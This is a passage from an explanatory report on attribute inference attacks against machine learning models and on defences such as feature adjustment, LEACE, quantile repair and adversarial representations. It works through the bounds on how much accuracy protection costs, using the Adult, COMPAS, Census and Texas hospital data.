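Unrepresentative data weakens imputation, much as having too little data does. When the attacker's 5,000 records came from the 266 hospitals with the fewest patients, where only 19% of patients were Hispanic, imputation identified 44 Hispanic patients instead of 62. Using the network's internal calculations instead of the imputer identified 49.

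These attacks use the model to learn about the population, and the people in its training data are no more exposed than anyone else. Jayaraman and Evans tested this by looking for patients to whom the imputer gave a low probability of being Hispanic but whose neuron scores were very high. There were about 76 in each run, and about 39 of them were Hispanic. The researchers deleted those 39 patients' records and retrained the model. On average, 23 of them were still exposed, along with 11 Hispanic patients who had not been exposed before.

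A hospital that only lets outsiders query its model has less to fear from this attack than one that publishes the model itself.

### Why some groups and records are easier to guess

An average over the whole table can hide people who are badly exposed. Suppose S is unrelated to the outcome in half of a table but has a correlation of 0.8 with it in the other half. By the formula above, someone guessing S from the outcome would be right 50% of the time in the first half and 90% in the second, but the average would be only 70%.

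Mehnaz and colleagues found large differences in attack accuracy between groups in the Adult dataset. Their label-only attack on a neural network correctly inferred marital status for 85.9% of women but only 62.4% of men. Among racial groups, it was most accurate for Black people, at 78.2%. The researchers call such differences "disparate vulnerability".

Most of the difference between women and men comes from how many of each are married. In Adult, 89% of the people married to a civilian spouse are men, and about one woman in six is married, compared with about 63% of men. Guessing that every woman is single and every man is married would be right for about 84% of women and 63% of men. The attack did little better than this for women and no better for men. An assessor comparing groups should therefore calculate balanced accuracy within each group.

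Kabir and colleagues' 2025 study found a more useful explanation for differences between groups: the strength of the correlation between S and the outcome. The researchers drew training sets from Census-19 and Texas-100X in which this correlation ranged from 0 to 0.9 in size. Above about 0.2 or 0.3, stronger correlations made the query attacks more accurate. When the researchers strengthened the correlation among women and weakened it among men, the attacks became more accurate for women and less accurate for men.

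An attacker who does not know anyone's S cannot calculate this correlation directly. The study therefore introduces "angular difference", which the attacker can calculate from a model's confidence scores. In an income model with marital status as the sensitive attribute, it works like this:

1. Query each person's record as married and as single, and keep the people for whom both predictions are right.
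2. Plot each person as a point, with the model's confidence for the married version on one axis and for the single version on the other.
3. Fit one line through the high earners' points and another through the low earners', and measure the angle between the lines.

If marital status doesn't affect the model's scores, everyone's two scores are equal, both lines follow the diagonal, and the angle is zero. If the model has learned that high earners tend to be married, it is more confident about high earners when they are listed as married and about low earners when they are listed as single, so the lines tilt in opposite directions.

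Kabir and colleagues tested whether this angle could rank groups by how exposed they were. For the states in Census-19, the ranking closely matched the attacks' success, with a rank correlation of 0.88 for the confidence-based attack and 0.91 for the label-only attack, where 1 is a perfect match. For patient groups in Texas-100X, the correlations were −0.93 and −0.92, so the ranking was almost exactly reversed. They count a reversed ranking as informative, but an attacker who does not know S would have no obvious way to tell it was reversed.

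They had also created the differences between these groups themselves, by setting the correlation to 0 in the first state, −0.01 in the next, and so on down to −0.50 in the last. The average size of these correlations is 0.25. At that size, the formula predicts 62.5% accuracy from the outcome alone, and the confidence-based attack was right 62.6% of the time. When the attacker used the angles to target only the most exposed 5% of records, accuracy rose to 73.3%, close to the 74% or 75% that the formula gives for the last few states.

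Adult is a better test because Kabir and colleagues did not resample it, so its correlation between marital status and income varies naturally between occupations, from −0.17 to −0.55. Targeting only a tenth of the records, chosen by occupation, raised the confidence-based attack's accuracy from 70.0% to 81.6%. Choosing them by type of employer, race and sex as well raised it to 86.7%. An imputer with matching data reached 81.5% when its targets were chosen by occupation and 77.9% when they were chosen by all four features.

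An attacker could do almost as well as the 86.7% without the model. Guessing that every high earner is married would be right for about 86% of them, and high earners make up a quarter of the table, while the 86.7% covers only a tenth. Some people in Adult are much easier to guess than the average suggests, but an attacker can find them from income alone. Kabir and colleagues' proposed defence, BCorr, makes the correlation similar in every group.

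Their 2026 study looks at individual records. It defines a record's neighbourhood, V_k(x), as the training records that have the same outcome and lie within a distance k of it on the other features. Each category that differs adds 1 to the distance, and differences in numeric features count in standard deviations. The record's neighbourhood similarity is the share of these neighbours with the same sensitive value:

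E(x) = (records in V_k(x) with the same S as x) / (all records in V_k(x))

If a married person has 40 neighbours and 30 are married, E is 0.75. A record counts as exposed if E is higher than the share of all records in the table that have the same value. With k set at 5, this rule correctly predicted whether the confidence-based attack would succeed for 88% of records in Census-19, 94% in Texas-100X and 97% in Adult. For the label-only attack, it was correct for 98% to 99% of records.

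The rule is so accurate because it picks out the people an imputer would guess correctly. In a table where half the people are married, E is above 0.5 when most of a person's neighbours share that person's marital status. An imputer that copied the majority of neighbours would be right about exactly these people. The label-only attack therefore makes nearly the same guesses as an imputer that knows the outcome. Of 50,000 records in each dataset, the rule classed 35,023 in Census-19 and 35,000 in Texas-100X as exposed, which is the 70% that anyone could guess from the outcome alone.

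The researchers also tested whether the neighbours cause the exposure. They chose 100 random people from Census-19, changed each person's neighbourhood so that half the neighbours were married and half single, and trained a new model each time. The two attacks then predicted marital status correctly for 51 and 49 of the 100 people, no better than chance. This is good evidence that the exposure comes from other people's records, so people would do little to prevent it by withdrawing their own. The study's defence, VESL, uses neighbourhood similarity to rebalance the training data.

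An outside attacker cannot calculate E because it depends on everyone's true S. Kabir and colleagues instead invent 2,000 neighbours for a person by changing some of that person's features, query the model about them, and calculate the angular difference. In Adult, both attacks were right for 83% of the quarter of records with the largest angles, compared with about 70% of all records. This is again no better than calling the high earners married. In Census-19, accuracy was only about four percentage points higher for the most exposed quarter than for the whole table, and the researchers accept that the method is not consistently effective.

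An assessor who has the true values of S can calculate E directly and see whose values are easiest to guess, but E does not show whether the model makes them easy to guess.

### When a model reveals how its inputs are related

A model can also help an attacker by revealing correlations between its inputs. In the two-zone town, zone and group have a correlation of 0.4. An attacker who learned this correlation and that group 1 is more common in zone A could guess people's group from their zone and be right 70% of the time, without seeing any records.

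Creţu, Guépin and de Montjoye (2024) study this risk in *Correlation Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. Their attacker knows how strongly each input is correlated with the outcome, which already limits how the inputs can be related to each other. If S has a correlation of a with the outcome and another feature has a correlation of b, the correlation between S and that feature must lie between

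ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

With correlations of 0.9 and 0.8, the correlation between S and the feature must lie between 0.46 and 0.98, so the attacker knows that the two tend to rise together. If both correlations are 0.4, the range is −0.68 to 1, and the attacker learns almost nothing.

An attacker with access to the model can narrow the range of possible correlations. The attacker generates artificial tables with many different correlations, trains a model on each, and trains another classifier to infer a table's correlations from its model's outputs, then applies that classifier to the target model. Creţu and her colleagues found that logistic regressions and neural networks trained on three real tables leaked correlations in this way. They also used the inferred correlations to guess individuals' sensitive attributes, which allowed attackers with less prior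 knowledge to succeed.

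## How far protection and accuracy can go together

Even a perfectly accurate classifier could reveal a sensitive attribute. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) reports that 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women in the Adult data earn more than $50,000. A model that predicted everyone's income category correctly would predict high incomes at those same rates, giving a demographic parity gap of 19.7 points. That gap is enough to guess a person's sex from the prediction with a balanced accuracy of ½(1 + 0.197) = 59.9%.

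*The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "fundamental leakage" for what the true answer to the prediction task reveals about S. This leakage depends on each group's outcome rate, the share of its members whose true outcome is positive (usually called the base rate in fairness research). *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) reports gaps in outcome rate of 13.2 percentage points between Black and white defendants in COMPAS and 8.6 points between white and non-white Californians in the Folktables income data. Perfect predictions would therefore reveal race with a balanced accuracy of 56.6% in COMPAS and 54.3% in Folktables.

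How much a feature appears to leak also depends on the measure. Stadler and colleagues compare an attacker's plain accuracy with that of always guessing the most common value. By that measure, income in the Adult dataset reveals nothing about sex. About 85% of high earners and 62% of low earners are men, so the best guess is "man" for both groups, and it is right 67% of the time whether or not the attacker knows the income.

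An imperfect model can leak more about group membership than a perfect one. Suppose 60% of applicants in zone A of the two-zone town would repay a loan and 40% in zone B, whatever their group. The repayment rates are then 54% in group 1 and 46% in group 0, so guessing the group from who actually repays gives a balanced accuracy of only 54%. A lender who knows only the zone and wants to make as few mistakes as possible approves everyone in zone A and nobody in zone B. This cut-off turns a 20-point difference in repayment rates between the zones into a 100-point difference in approval rates. The decisions are right 60% of the time, but the parity gap is now 40 points and the colleague can guess the group with 70% accuracy.

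Something similar may have happened in COMPAS, where an attack by Aalmoes and colleagues predicted race from an ordinary model's decisions with a balanced accuracy of 62%. This is only roughly comparable with Smola and Smola's 56.6%, because the two studies used somewhat different sets of defendants.

### The fewest errors that protection allows

Zhao and Gordon proved how much accuracy a model must lose for its decisions to be independent of S. Let p be the outcome rate in one group, and q the rate at which the model gives that group's members a positive decision. Wrong positive decisions raise q relative to p and wrong negative ones lower it, so q − p equals the rate of wrong positives minus the rate of wrong negatives. The group's error rate, E, is the sum of these two rates, so it is at least |q − p|.

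If decisions are independent of S, both groups have the same q. Adding their error rates gives

E₁ + E₀ ≥ |p₁ − q| + |q − p₀| ≥ |p₁ − p₀|

If a model answers "yes" for the same share q of women and men, its error rates for the two sexes must add up to at least the outcome gap, which is 19.7 points in Adult. At least one sex therefore has an error rate of 9.85% or more. The choice of q affects how the errors are split between the sexes. When q is 11.3%, the model can classify every woman correctly but must be wrong about at least 19.7% of men. When q is 31.0%, it can classify every man correctly but must be wrong about at least 19.7% of women.

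The sum counts both groups equally, whatever their size. Women make up only 32.7% of this data, so the smallest possible overall error is 0.327 × 19.7% = 6.4%, which a model could reach only by making all its mistakes about women.

Most defences leave some gap in place. The triangle inequality extends the bound to them, because the direct distance from p₁ to p₀ can't be longer than the route through q₁ and q₀:

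|p₁ − p₀| ≤ |p₁ − q₁| + |q₁ − q₀| + |q₀ − p₀|

The first and last terms on the right are at most E₁ and E₀, and the middle one is the parity gap. So

E₁ + E₀ ≥ outcome gap − parity gap

To keep the best guess of someone's sex below 55% balanced accuracy, an organisation using the Adult dataset must keep the parity gap under 10 points. The error rates will then add up to more than 9.7 points. The table shows the limits for other balanced-accuracy targets.

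| Best guess of sex from the decision | Parity gap | Smallest sum of error rates | Smallest overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59.9% | 19.7 points | 0 | 0 |
| 55% | 10 points | 9.7 points | 3.2% |
| 52% | 4 points | 15.7 points | 5.1% |
| 50% | 0 | 19.7 points | 6.4% |

The same limits apply to a representation, which is a re-encoded version of a person's features. As with soft scores, the balanced accuracy of the best attack on a representation limits the parity gap of any decision based on it. If that accuracy is 55%, the error rates of any income model built on the representation add up to at least 9.7 points.

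Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2019), in *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation*, derive a bound specifically for privacy. It uses the attacker's "advantage", which for the best attack is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, and a different measure of how far apart the groups' outcomes are, the Jensen–Shannon distance:

E₁ + E₀ ≥ ½(distance − √advantage)²

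This formula holds when the advantage is no larger than the square of the distance. It is correct but much weaker than the earlier one on Adult, where it implies that complete protection requires error rates that add up to at least 2.2 points, rather than 19.7. Zhao and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows nothing about a person except the representation, so their result covers the colleague but not the neighbour.

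### Why the real cost differs from the bound

Real models make errors even without protection. The error rates of Zhao and Gordon's ordinary neural network on Adult already added up to 27.5 points, so the bound did not require any more errors. Protection at first added little error, cutting the parity gap from 18.9 to 3.2 points while overall error rose from 15.7% to 16.6%.

Protection can have this small an effect on accuracy because many decisions are close calls. If someone has a 48% chance of a high income, answering "no" is wrong 48% of the time and answering "yes" is wrong 52% of the time, so switching the answer adds only 4 points to the chance of an error. Switching the answer for someone with a 5% chance adds 90 points. Switching the answers for people nearest the cut-off therefore narrows a gap with the least loss of accuracy.

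Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, use this to estimate the best accuracy that anyone could achieve for each size of gap. The best classifier has a separate cut-off for each group:

cut-off = ½ ± λ / (2 × the group's share of the population)

The cut-off goes up for the group with more positive decisions and down for the other, and a larger λ gives a smaller gap between the groups' rates of positive decisions. On Adult, λ = 0.1 would put the cut-off at 57% for men and 35% for women. The smaller group's cut-off moves further because changing one person's decision affects a small group's rate more.

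The method needs only each person's group and probability of a positive outcome. Sharma and colleagues set the cut-offs on one part of the data and measure the error and the gap on the rest. On Adult, with probabilities from a logistic regression, their estimated errors were lower than those of every protective method they compared. An assessor can use the resulting curve of error against gap to see whether a protective method loses more accuracy than necessary, although better probabilities could lower the curve further.

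Separate cut-offs hide S from the colleague but expose it to the neighbour, because the model now uses S. An applicant with a 45% chance is approved if female and refused if male, so the neighbour, who knows the applicant's features and the two cut-offs, can infer the applicant's sex from the decision.

The loss of accuracy can also be much larger than the bound implies. In the earlier example, the lender knows only the zone, and 60% of people repay in zone A and 40% in zone B. The error rate is 40% in each group, so the two rates add up to 80 points, far above the 8-point outcome gap. If the lender doesn't use group as an input, its decisions can be independent of group only if they ignore the zone, which cuts accuracy from 60% to 50%. With group as an input, it could close the gap in approval rates and still be right 56% of the time.

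Equal outcome rates make the bound zero, but protection can still reduce accuracy. Suppose group 1 has a 56% chance of repaying in zone A and 36% in zone B, while group 0 has a 64% chance in zone A and 44% in zone B. Half of each group repays overall. A lender who knows only the zone can predict repayment correctly 58% of the time, and ignoring the zone lowers accuracy to 50%.

Protection doesn't reduce accuracy when the proxy adds nothing to the prediction. If half the people in each zone would repay, whatever their group, the lender can drop the zone and remove the whole gap without losing accuracy. The loss is small if other features already contain most of the proxy's information about the outcome.

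Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, found that reducing disparities between groups lowered accuracy only slightly on a Folktables task about public health insurance. For sex, age and race separately, they measured how far each group's rate of positive decisions was from the overall rate, as a percentage of the overall rate. The best method, which used separate cut-offs for each group, reduced the largest gap from 50% to 10%, while accuracy fell from 78.8% to 77.5%.

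### The extra cost of equal error rates

An organisation may want equalised odds as well as protection from the colleague. If both groups have true positive rate t and false positive rate f, a group with outcome rate p receives positive decisions at a rate of f + p(t − f). Subtracting one group's rate from the other's gives

parity gap = outcome gap × |t − f|

Closing the parity gap completely therefore forces t and f to be equal, unless the outcome rates already are. A person who would repay is then no more likely to get a loan than one who would not. Smola and Smola turn this into a limit on overall error:

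error ≥ (smaller of p and 1 − p) × (1 − parity gap / outcome gap)

Here p is the overall outcome rate, about 24.6% in the Adult dataset. With equalised odds and a 10-point parity gap, a classifier's error is at least 12.1%, compared with 3.2% if error rates may differ between groups. With equalised odds and no parity gap, the error is at least 24.6%, the same as predicting "no" for everyone.

Smola and Smola proved a similar limit for representations and tested three existing methods for learning them on the Adult, COMPAS and California income data. Most of the representations retained much less information about the outcome than the limit allowed, so a good part of the information loss was avoidable.

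### Hiding one attribute and hiding everything else

All these bounds concern a single named attribute. Removing information about that attribute can leave a useful representation. Suppose a town has three zones of 500 people, and group 1 makes up 70% of zone A, 30% of zone B and 50% of zone C. In C, 90% of people would repay a loan, compared with 30% in A and B. The lender passes on only whether an applicant lives in C. This reveals nothing about group, because group 1 makes up half of C and half of A and B combined, but it raises the accuracy of predicting repayment from 50% to 77%.

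*Information Bottleneck under Perfect Privacy* (2026) studies the general question of how much information about the outcome a representation can contain if it contains none about S. Sometimes it can't contain any. In the two-zone town, for example, any re-encoding of the zone that hides the group also hides the zone.

The three-zone representation still reveals other information. It raises the chance of correctly guessing an applicant's zone from one-third to two-thirds. If most people in zone C are married, it also reveals something about marital status.

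Some researchers have hoped to prevent this leakage with least privilege, a principle from computer security that gives a program only the access it needs. A least-privilege representation would contain only what the task requires. Stadler and colleagues defined the idea precisely and proved that it conflicts with usefulness.

They measure usefulness as a gain. To calculate it, they divide the accuracy with the representation by the accuracy of the best guess without it, then take the base-2 logarithm, so doubling the accuracy is a gain of 1 bit. In the three-zone town, the representation's gain is log₂(76.7/50) = 0.62 bits for repayment and 1 bit for the zone.

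Let Z be the representation, X the features and Y the true outcome. Their first definition limits the gain for every attribute S other than Y to some number γ:

Pr[guess S correctly from Z] / Pr[guess S correctly without Z] ≤ 2^γ

The first theorem is that if a representation Z makes the outcome Y easier to guess, it makes some other attribute easier to guess by at least as much. No representation can therefore keep the gain for every other attribute to at most γ and have a gain of more than γ for Y. The other attribute could be almost a copy of the outcome, such as "would repay and was not born on 29 February".

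The second definition therefore subtracts fundamental leakage by giving the attacker the true outcome in both cases:

Pr[guess S correctly from Z and Y] / Pr[guess S correctly from Y] ≤ 2^γ

The second theorem is that this also rules out a gain of more than γ for Y. Both theorems also hold with mutual information instead of the gain as the measure of usefulness.

In the three-zone town, an attacker who already knows whether each person would repay can guess the zone correctly 53% of the time. The representation raises this to 67%, a gain of 0.32 bits. This is less than the 0.62 bits for repayment, so the theorem implies that an attacker would gain more when guessing some other attribute.

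Both theorems assume that every outcome y is possible for every set of features x (P(y | x) > 0), so learning the outcome never rules out any set of features. Stadler and colleagues show that, as a result, the largest possible leak from Z is the same whether or not the attacker knows Y. That leak is at least as large as Z's gain for Y, because Y is one of the things Z helps an attacker guess.

The assumption is reasonable for loan repayment, since even a very safe borrower might default. It fails if the features completely determine the answer, and releasing only the answer then satisfies the second definition perfectly. For example, if the task is to apply the rule "approve everyone in zone A", the decision reveals nothing beyond itself, but the colleague can still use it to guess the group with 70% accuracy. Stadler and colleagues stress that least privilege does not prevent every harmful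 inference.

The theorems guarantee only that some attribute leaks. It doesn't have to be race or age, and it may be one that nobody cares about. The proof of the first theorem finds the attribute that leaks most by splitting common inputs into pieces as rare as the rarest input, so that no piece is easy to guess in advance. In the three-zone town, where the zones are equally common, this attribute is the zone. In a large table, it could be an exact combination of dozens of answers. A defender who wants to hide race can give the same representation to people who differ in ways related to race, but a useful representation still has to distinguish some people, and someone could infer the attribute that distinguishes them.

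Stadler and colleagues tested this on 13,143 photographs of faces with 12 labels, such as "smiling" and "male". They trained a network to predict one label, then gave an attacker the output of its last internal layer and the true task label, and had the attacker guess another label. For every task, at least one other label had a larger gain than the task itself. When they trained the network to hide the label that leaked most, that leak shrank but another label's gain still exceeded the task's, which they call a "whack-a-mole" effect.

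They found the same pattern in tabular data. On Adult, they trained an income model with a protective method and tested age, education, race and sex. Two of the four had larger gains than income. In Texas hospital records, every task they tried had at least one attribute with a larger gain than the task itself.

A leak can be small even when an attacker gains more information about a protected attribute than the classifier gains about its target. Zhao and Gordon's ordinary network predicted income correctly 84.3% of the time, compared with 75.4% for always answering "no", a gain of only 0.16 bits. An attacker would exceed that gain by raising the accuracy of guessing sex from 67% to just over 75%.

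Stadler and colleagues also conclude that least privilege preserves no more usefulness than local differential privacy, which randomises each person's data before release so that any two people could have produced the same result with similar probability. They prove that local differential privacy with parameter ε (using powers of 2) also satisfies least privilege with γ = ε, so the same upper limit on usefulness applies to both. Within that limit, however, least privilege can preserve more usefulness. For two equally common zones, a lender could report the true zone 71% of the time under least privilege with γ = 0.5, but only 59% of the time under local differential privacy with ε = 0.5.

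### When the recorded outcomes are wrong

Every bound on accuracy counts a decision as an error if it disagrees with the recorded outcome. If the records are biased, some of the decisions counted as errors are correct. Suppose 60% of each group repaid their loans, but staff wrongly recorded a third of the repayers in group 0 as defaulters. The recorded repayment rates are then 40% in group 0 and 60% in group 1, so the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 20 points for any model without a parity gap. A model that approved exactly the people who repaid would have no parity gap and make no real mistakes, but its measured error rate would be 20% in group 0 and zero in group 1.

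Biased labels can also do a lot of damage during training. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) changed some of the disadvantaged group's positive training labels to negative. This strongly affected the model's true positive rate for that group and affected fairness considerably more than reducing the group's share of the training data did.

Defrance and colleagues tested protection methods on real biased labels, using records of 856 school students that included both their actual results and people's predictions of those results. They trained models on the predictions. Making the models fairer reduced their accuracy against the predictions but increased it against the actual results. The methods that seemed to lose the least accuracy when scored against the predictions did worse against the actual results. This is a single small dataset, and the actual results may contain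 some bias too.

*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) shows that, in theory, training on biased data with a fairness constraint can produce the classifier that is most accurate on the true data. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) extends this result to any data distribution, but only if the most accurate classifier already satisfies the constraint and is robust, and the bias meets certain conditions.

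Their result requires equal true positive rates, but decisions that meet this constraint can still reveal S. If true outcome rates differ between groups, a model that hides S completely must make some errors about true outcomes. Before accepting a loss of accuracy as unavoidable, an assessor can recalculate the outcome gap on a sample of people with independently checked outcomes.

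## Removing, adjusting or re-encoding the revealing features

An organisation can reduce what its data reveal about a sensitive attribute by deleting columns, changing their values, replacing each row with a code, or asking people for less information. Because these methods change the data rather than a single model, they can also protect people from models that others train on the data later.

### Deleting columns

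Deleting S changes the data least. It stops attackers from submitting a record once with each value of S and comparing the outputs, but it leaves the proxies in place. Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, used a table of more than 55,000 patients with 112 features and no age column. They trained a small neural network to predict whether a patient's Charlson index, an estimate of the risk of death, was above zero. An attacker who saw only the output of the network's last internal layer could identify a patient's age band, out of nine, with 32.5% accuracy, compared with 16% for always guessing the most common band.

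The next step is to delete the proxies too. In the two-zone town, doing so removed anywhere from none to all of the model's predictive value, and most real features fall in between. When Sharma removed education from a model that predicts income in the Folktables data for California, AUC fell from 0.896 to 0.887.

That is a modest loss for one column, but deleting one column may achieve little. Bertrand and Kamenica, for example, could predict gender from purchases even without the most revealing items. An organisation that relied on deletion to protect gender in such a table would have to remove many weak proxies, and each removal could reduce accuracy further.

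### Adjusting one column

A less drastic choice is to keep an altered version of the column. Sharma's example is trimming the length of a credit history, which could be a proxy for age. If a lender recorded every history longer than 15 years as 15 years, a 40-year history would no longer identify someone as old, but the model could still distinguish 2 years from 10.

Sharma's feature adjuster learns a correction for each person instead of applying one rule to everybody:

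1. Choose a feature that failed the proxy test, and gather the other features that passed it.
2. Train a model, g, that takes a person's other features and produces a correction. The adjusted value is the original value plus g(other features).
3. Sort people by adjusted value into ten bins and find the highest share of group members in any bin. Train g to minimise (highest share)² + λ × (average squared correction), where a smaller λ allows larger corrections.
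4. Repeat with several values of λ, and keep a version that passes the proxy test and still predicts better than deleting the feature.
5. For each new person, calculate the correction from the other features and give the model only the adjusted value. This step doesn't use S.

Training requires a quantity that changes smoothly, but a bin's count jumps whenever a person's value crosses the bin's edge. Sharma therefore uses weights to spread each person's count across nearby bins, and replaces the maximum with a smooth approximation.

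Suppose short credit histories mostly belong to young people, many of them students. The adjuster could add years to students' histories so that they overlap with those of older applicants, and a short history is no longer strong evidence of youth.

Sharma tested the method on education in the California data, where having no high-school diploma was a proxy for "some other race". As a control, Sharma added random noise to the education column.

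| Version of the education column | Highest group share | AUC gained over deleting the column |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 0.294 | +0.0102 |
| Moderate noise | 0.256 | +0.0011 |
| Heavy noise | 0.195 | −0.0003 |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.2 | 0.240 | +0.0091 |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.05 | 0.161 | +0.0079 |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.001 | 0.140 | +0.0052 |
| Deleted | 0.114 | 0 |

With λ at 0.05, the column kept 77% of its value for predicting income, while the strength of its evidence for group membership fell from 3.16 to 1.45. Noise removed all of the column's predictive value before lowering the highest share that far. In experiments on artificial data, strongly predictive proxies kept 68% to 90% of their value after adjustment.

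However, Sharma designed the adjuster to limit what one column reveals by itself, and acknowledges that several features can each pass the test and still reveal S together. In fact, the adjuster can correct the right people only because the other features contain information about S, and those features stay in the table.

The correction is also reversible. Anyone who knows g and a person's other features can subtract the correction and recover the original value, so for them the adjusted table reveals exactly as much about S as before. A flexible model might also partly learn to undo the correction, which could help explain why it loses so little accuracy. The adjuster may satisfy a column-by-column review, but it doesn't protect an applicant from the neighbour. Whether it protects against the colleague depends on the final model's outputs, but Sharma's experiments measure the adjusted column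 and the model's accuracy.

### Making the groups' averages or distributions match

Another approach removes the linear relationship between each feature and S. The simplest version fits a regression that predicts the feature from S and keeps only the part that S doesn't explain. With two groups, this means subtracting each group's average from its members' values.

This can go badly wrong. Suppose the lender codes zone A as 1 and zone B as 0. The average is 0.7 in group 1 and 0.3 in group 0, and subtracting these gives four different values:

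| | Lives in zone A | Lives in zone B |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.3 | −0.7 |
| Group 0 | 0.7 | −0.3 |

Subtracting each group's mean makes both groups average zero, so the correlation between the column and group membership is zero. But because the amount subtracted depended on each person's group, each adjusted value belongs to only one group. Anyone who sees the adjusted column can tell everybody's group with certainty, while the original column allowed only 70% accuracy.

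The effect is milder for features such as income, where the two groups' adjusted values overlap, but it also occurs outside toy examples. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) worked with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from an image. They tried to hide whether patients in chest X-rays had a chest tube by subtracting the part of the embeddings explained by the tube. Among patients with the same diagnosis, this made the tube easier for a neural network to detect, raising its AUC by between 0.066 and 0.142 compared with the untouched embeddings.

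LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, avoids this problem by applying the same formula to everyone, without using the person's own S. It removes one weighted combination of the features, chosen to make the groups' averages equal while changing the data as little as possible. Suppose two uncorrelated test scores have the same spread, and group 1 averages five points more than group 0 on both. LEACE removes the sum of the scores and keeps the difference between them, which has the same average in both groups. The two-zone town has only one column, so LEACE has to give everyone the same value, which amounts to deleting the zone.

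After LEACE, no linear model can predict S from the altered features better than a constant guess, at least on the data used to fit the formula, but a nonlinear model still can. He and colleagues tested 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of celebrities, treating one attribute in each pair as the task and the other as sensitive. After erasure, linear attacks on new images had average AUCs of 0.54 to 0.55, while neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90.

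Quantile repair, which Feldman and colleagues used to alter their tables, gives both groups the same distribution of each feature, rather than only the same average. It replaces each person's value with the value at the same rank in a common distribution. Suppose the median credit score is 700 in group 1 and 640 in group 0. In a simple version that sets the common distribution midway between the two groups' values, the median person in each group gets 670. If the 90th percentiles are 780 and 740, people at that rank get 760. People keep their order within their own group, and an organisation that wants to lose less accuracy can move each value only part of the way towards its replacement.

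After a complete repair, no single column helps anyone guess S by itself, but several columns together still can. In the earlier example, zone and home ownership together identify everybody's group, but each has the same distribution in both groups, so neither LEACE nor quantile repair would change anything. Del Barrio and colleagues repair features jointly using optimal transport, a mathematical theory of moving one distribution onto another. This addresses the problem in principle, but it requires a good estimate of how all the features vary together in each group.

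Quantile repair also requires S for every new applicant, because the lender has to know which group's ranking to use. Treating applicants differently by group may itself count as disparate treatment. Somebody who knows both an applicant's real score and the repaired one can infer the group from the direction of the change. A drop from 700 to 670 indicates group 1, and a rise from 640 to 670 indicates group 0.

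### What erasure leaves among people with the same outcome

Even if erasure hides the sensitive attribute S across the whole population, S can remain detectable among people with the same outcome. He and colleagues prove that linear erasure cannot avoid this if outcome rates differ between groups and a linear model can still predict the outcome from the data.

A lending example shows why. Suppose 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 0 repay their loans. A linear score averages 0.7 for people who repay and 0.2 for people who default, whatever their group. The average score is then 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5 in group 1 and 0.4 in group 0. Erasure has to close this gap of 0.1. If it keeps the 0.5-point difference between repayers and defaulters in each group, it must lower everyone's score in group 1 by 0.1 relative to group 0. Among people who repaid, a low score is now a clue that someone belongs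 to group 1. In general, if repaying raises the score equally in both groups, the shift is

(difference in repayment rates) × (difference in score between repayers and defaulters)

This is closely related to the conflict between demographic parity and equalised odds, but it arises in the data before anyone makes a decision.

The chest X-rays show how an ordinary test can miss leakage. The authorised task was to detect a collapsed lung, which 88% of patients with a chest tube had, compared with 11% of those without one. After LEACE, an attack on the embeddings could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUC of 0.771, down from 0.870 before erasure. A test across all patients would miss this, because He and colleagues' attack reached an AUC of only 0.804, below the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis alone. LEACE also reduced a linear model's AUC for the diagnosis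 from 0.907 to 0.731.

He and colleagues propose a version that equalises averages within each diagnosis and leaves the overall link between tube and diagnosis unchanged. It raised the linear model's AUC to 0.865, with almost the same leakage among patients with the same diagnosis (0.767). An attacker who saw only the embeddings reached an AUC of 0.857, higher than after ordinary LEACE.

The proof applies to any table of numbers, including yes-or-no columns coded as 1 and 0. The measured effects may not carry over to a loan table, which may have only a dozen columns, because each image embedding had 768 numbers. Which version of LEACE to use depends on whether the observer knows if the applicant repaid. Ordinary LEACE is aimed at the colleague, who doesn't know. For somebody at a credit bureau, who may know, equalising averages separately among repayers and defaulters would be more relevant.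 In either case, an assessor should also run a nonlinear attack on each of these two groups separately.

### Training a representation to hide the attribute

The methods above change columns but keep them recognisable. A learned representation replaces the whole row with a new set of numbers. In adversarial training, three models learn together. An encoder converts a person's features into the representation, a classifier uses it to predict the outcome, and an adversary uses it to guess S. The adversary's training reduces its own error, while the encoder and classifier learn to minimise

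task error − λ × adversary's error

A larger λ puts more weight on hiding S. The same idea applied to a model's outputs is called adversarial debiasing.

An encoder can still reveal S when the adversary can no longer predict it. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a network to predict the sentiment of tweets while hiding whether the author was Black or white. Earlier researchers had estimated the race labels from location and wording, and the two groups were equal in size. The adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, no better than chance. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new attacker with the same design on the same tweets. It predicted race correctly 56.0% of the time, and 59.7% on tweets that the encoder had never seen. Without any protection, an attacker had reached 64.5%.

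The likely reason is that the adversary has to learn while the encoder keeps changing. The encoder is trained only against the current adversary, whereas a later attacker can study the finished encoder for as long as they like. Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, more weight on hiding race, and several adversaries at once. All of these helped somewhat, but none removed the leak completely.

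Song and Shmatikov found the same weakness in the patient table. They compared adversarial training with a method that penalises an estimate of the mutual information between the representation and S. They then trained a new attacker on each representation.

| Representation | Charlson prediction correct | Age band guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Always naming the most common answer | 66.3% | 16.0% |
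| No protection | 84.3% | 32.5% |
| Adversarial training | 80.2% | 32.0% |
| Mutual-information penalty | 82.6% | 26.6% |

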